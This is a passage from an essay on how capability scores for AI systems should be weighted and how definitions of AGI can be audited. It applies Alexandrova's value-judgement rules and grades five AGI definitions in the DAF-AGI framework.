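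Alexandrova distinguishes this from the better-known problem of *inductive risk*, in which the harm a mistake would do affects how much evidence to demand. A regulator may act on weak evidence that a drug causes heart attacks because people would die if it ignored a true warning. But the claim about commuting depends on a view of what well-being is, no matter how much evidence we demand for it.

She proposes that researchers who make mixed claims should make the value judgements in their methods explicit, check whether those judgements hold up across people's disagreements, and consult the relevant parties. Psychologists have three main accounts of well-being: happiness, satisfaction with life, and good functioning. If long commutes are associated with less of all three, the finding does not depend on which account is right. If they reduce happiness but increase satisfaction, researchers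 should report both results instead of a single result about "well-being".

The same check separates good claims about machines from bad ones. GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on the AGI score under almost any choice of weights, but the claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI depends on the particular weights used.

Consultation is harder to apply. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a summary of the argument, says that legitimacy depends on openness, inclusion of the relevant parties and attention to conflicts of values, not on getting well-being "right". For a score that affects hiring, the relevant parties would include workers as well as employers. They may well disagree about the weights, and consulting them does not by itself produce one set. Even if most of them agree, they can be wrong about facts, such as how likely someone is to try to release a pathogen.

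Other justifications for a weighting leave more or less of it to be decided by consultation. A justification from inductive logic would leave none of it, because the weights would follow from rules of reasoning that apply to everyone. But the simplicity prior still depends on a choice of reference machine, and a good rule for forming beliefs is not necessarily a good rule for crediting success on tasks.

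Weighting abilities by how well they predict success leaves much less to opinion than Alexandrova's rules do on their own. Suppose a firm's records show that ten extra points for memory raise a system's success rate by 6 points in customer support and 2 in programming, while ten extra points for mathematics raise it by 1 point in support and 5 in programming. Memory should then count six times as much as mathematics in a score for support work, and two-fifths as much in a score for programming. Equal weights would therefore be wrong for either job. The records don't show which job matters more, so a score covering both would still need a value judgement.

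Weighting tasks by their stakes also combines empirical questions with value judgments. Threat models and trials can provide evidence about how much a system raises an attacker's chance of success, but they cannot settle how to compare deaths with financial losses. The people at risk have the strongest claim to a say in that comparison.

Realists are right that task weights can be mistaken, but the clearest mistakes are weights that are wrong for a particular purpose. Once an evaluator has chosen an outcome to predict or a harm to prevent, evidence can show that some weights are wrong. No comparable evidence exists yet about weights for intelligence in general.

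### An audit of definitions of AGI

A government that has to decide whether a system counts as AGI also needs to know whether a definition is clear enough to apply and who controls it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a framework called DAF-AGI for this purpose. It grades a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Operationalizability:** competent people could turn it into a test and agree on the result.
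- **Generality:** it requires breadth across different domains, which nobody can quietly change after seeing a system's results.
- **Autonomy:** it states whether the system must set its own goals.
- **Reference standard:** it specifies what the system has to match, such as a median adult or an expert.
- **Stability:** the same rule gives comparable results over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not grade the audit or add up the five criteria, so the framework does not need to weight them.

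He applies the criteria to five kinds of definition. The first covers any system that beats people at many cognitive tasks. The others are the OpenAI Charter's definition, Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (which grades systems by the depth and breadth of their performance), the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns.

| Definition | Operationalizability | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability |
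|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| AGI score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He then tests a claim that AGI has already arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the first definition can support it, and only if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. *Levels of AGI* had placed the systems it examined at its lowest level, "Emerging". The AGI score and Chollet's approach did not support the claim either, and the Charter's definition could not settle it without evidence about how much work the systems could take over. A sixth position, that AGI has no single correct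 definition, provides no yes-or-no answer. In effect, this applies Alexandrova's second rule to definitions, and the claim fails the check because the answer changes with the definition.

The verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is out of date. For Chollet's approach, Aguilera Briones cites a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher on the benchmark's next version.

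Some of the grades are also open to dispute. The AGI score gets a high grade for operationalizability because it draws on a century of work on human tests. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different testers may give the same system different scores, which suggests that "partial" would be fairer. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the grades alone, and he says that other people need to apply the framework before it counts as validated. The five examples don't include Legg and Hutter's measure, which would probably get a high grade for generality and a low one for operationalizability because nobody can compute it.

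The criteria suit someone who has to give a public yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other purposes, such as early protection against risk, would call for other priorities. A regulator with that aim might accept a vaguer definition that sometimes caused false alarms, because waiting for one that everyone could apply in the same way might mean acting too late.

Auditing who controls a definition is useful whatever the purpose. Aguilera Briones records that OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and can revise it internally without disclosing how. He notes that having a stake in the verdict doesn't make a definition false. But that stake gives governments a reason to want someone else to certify the result, particularly if a contract or regulation depends on it.
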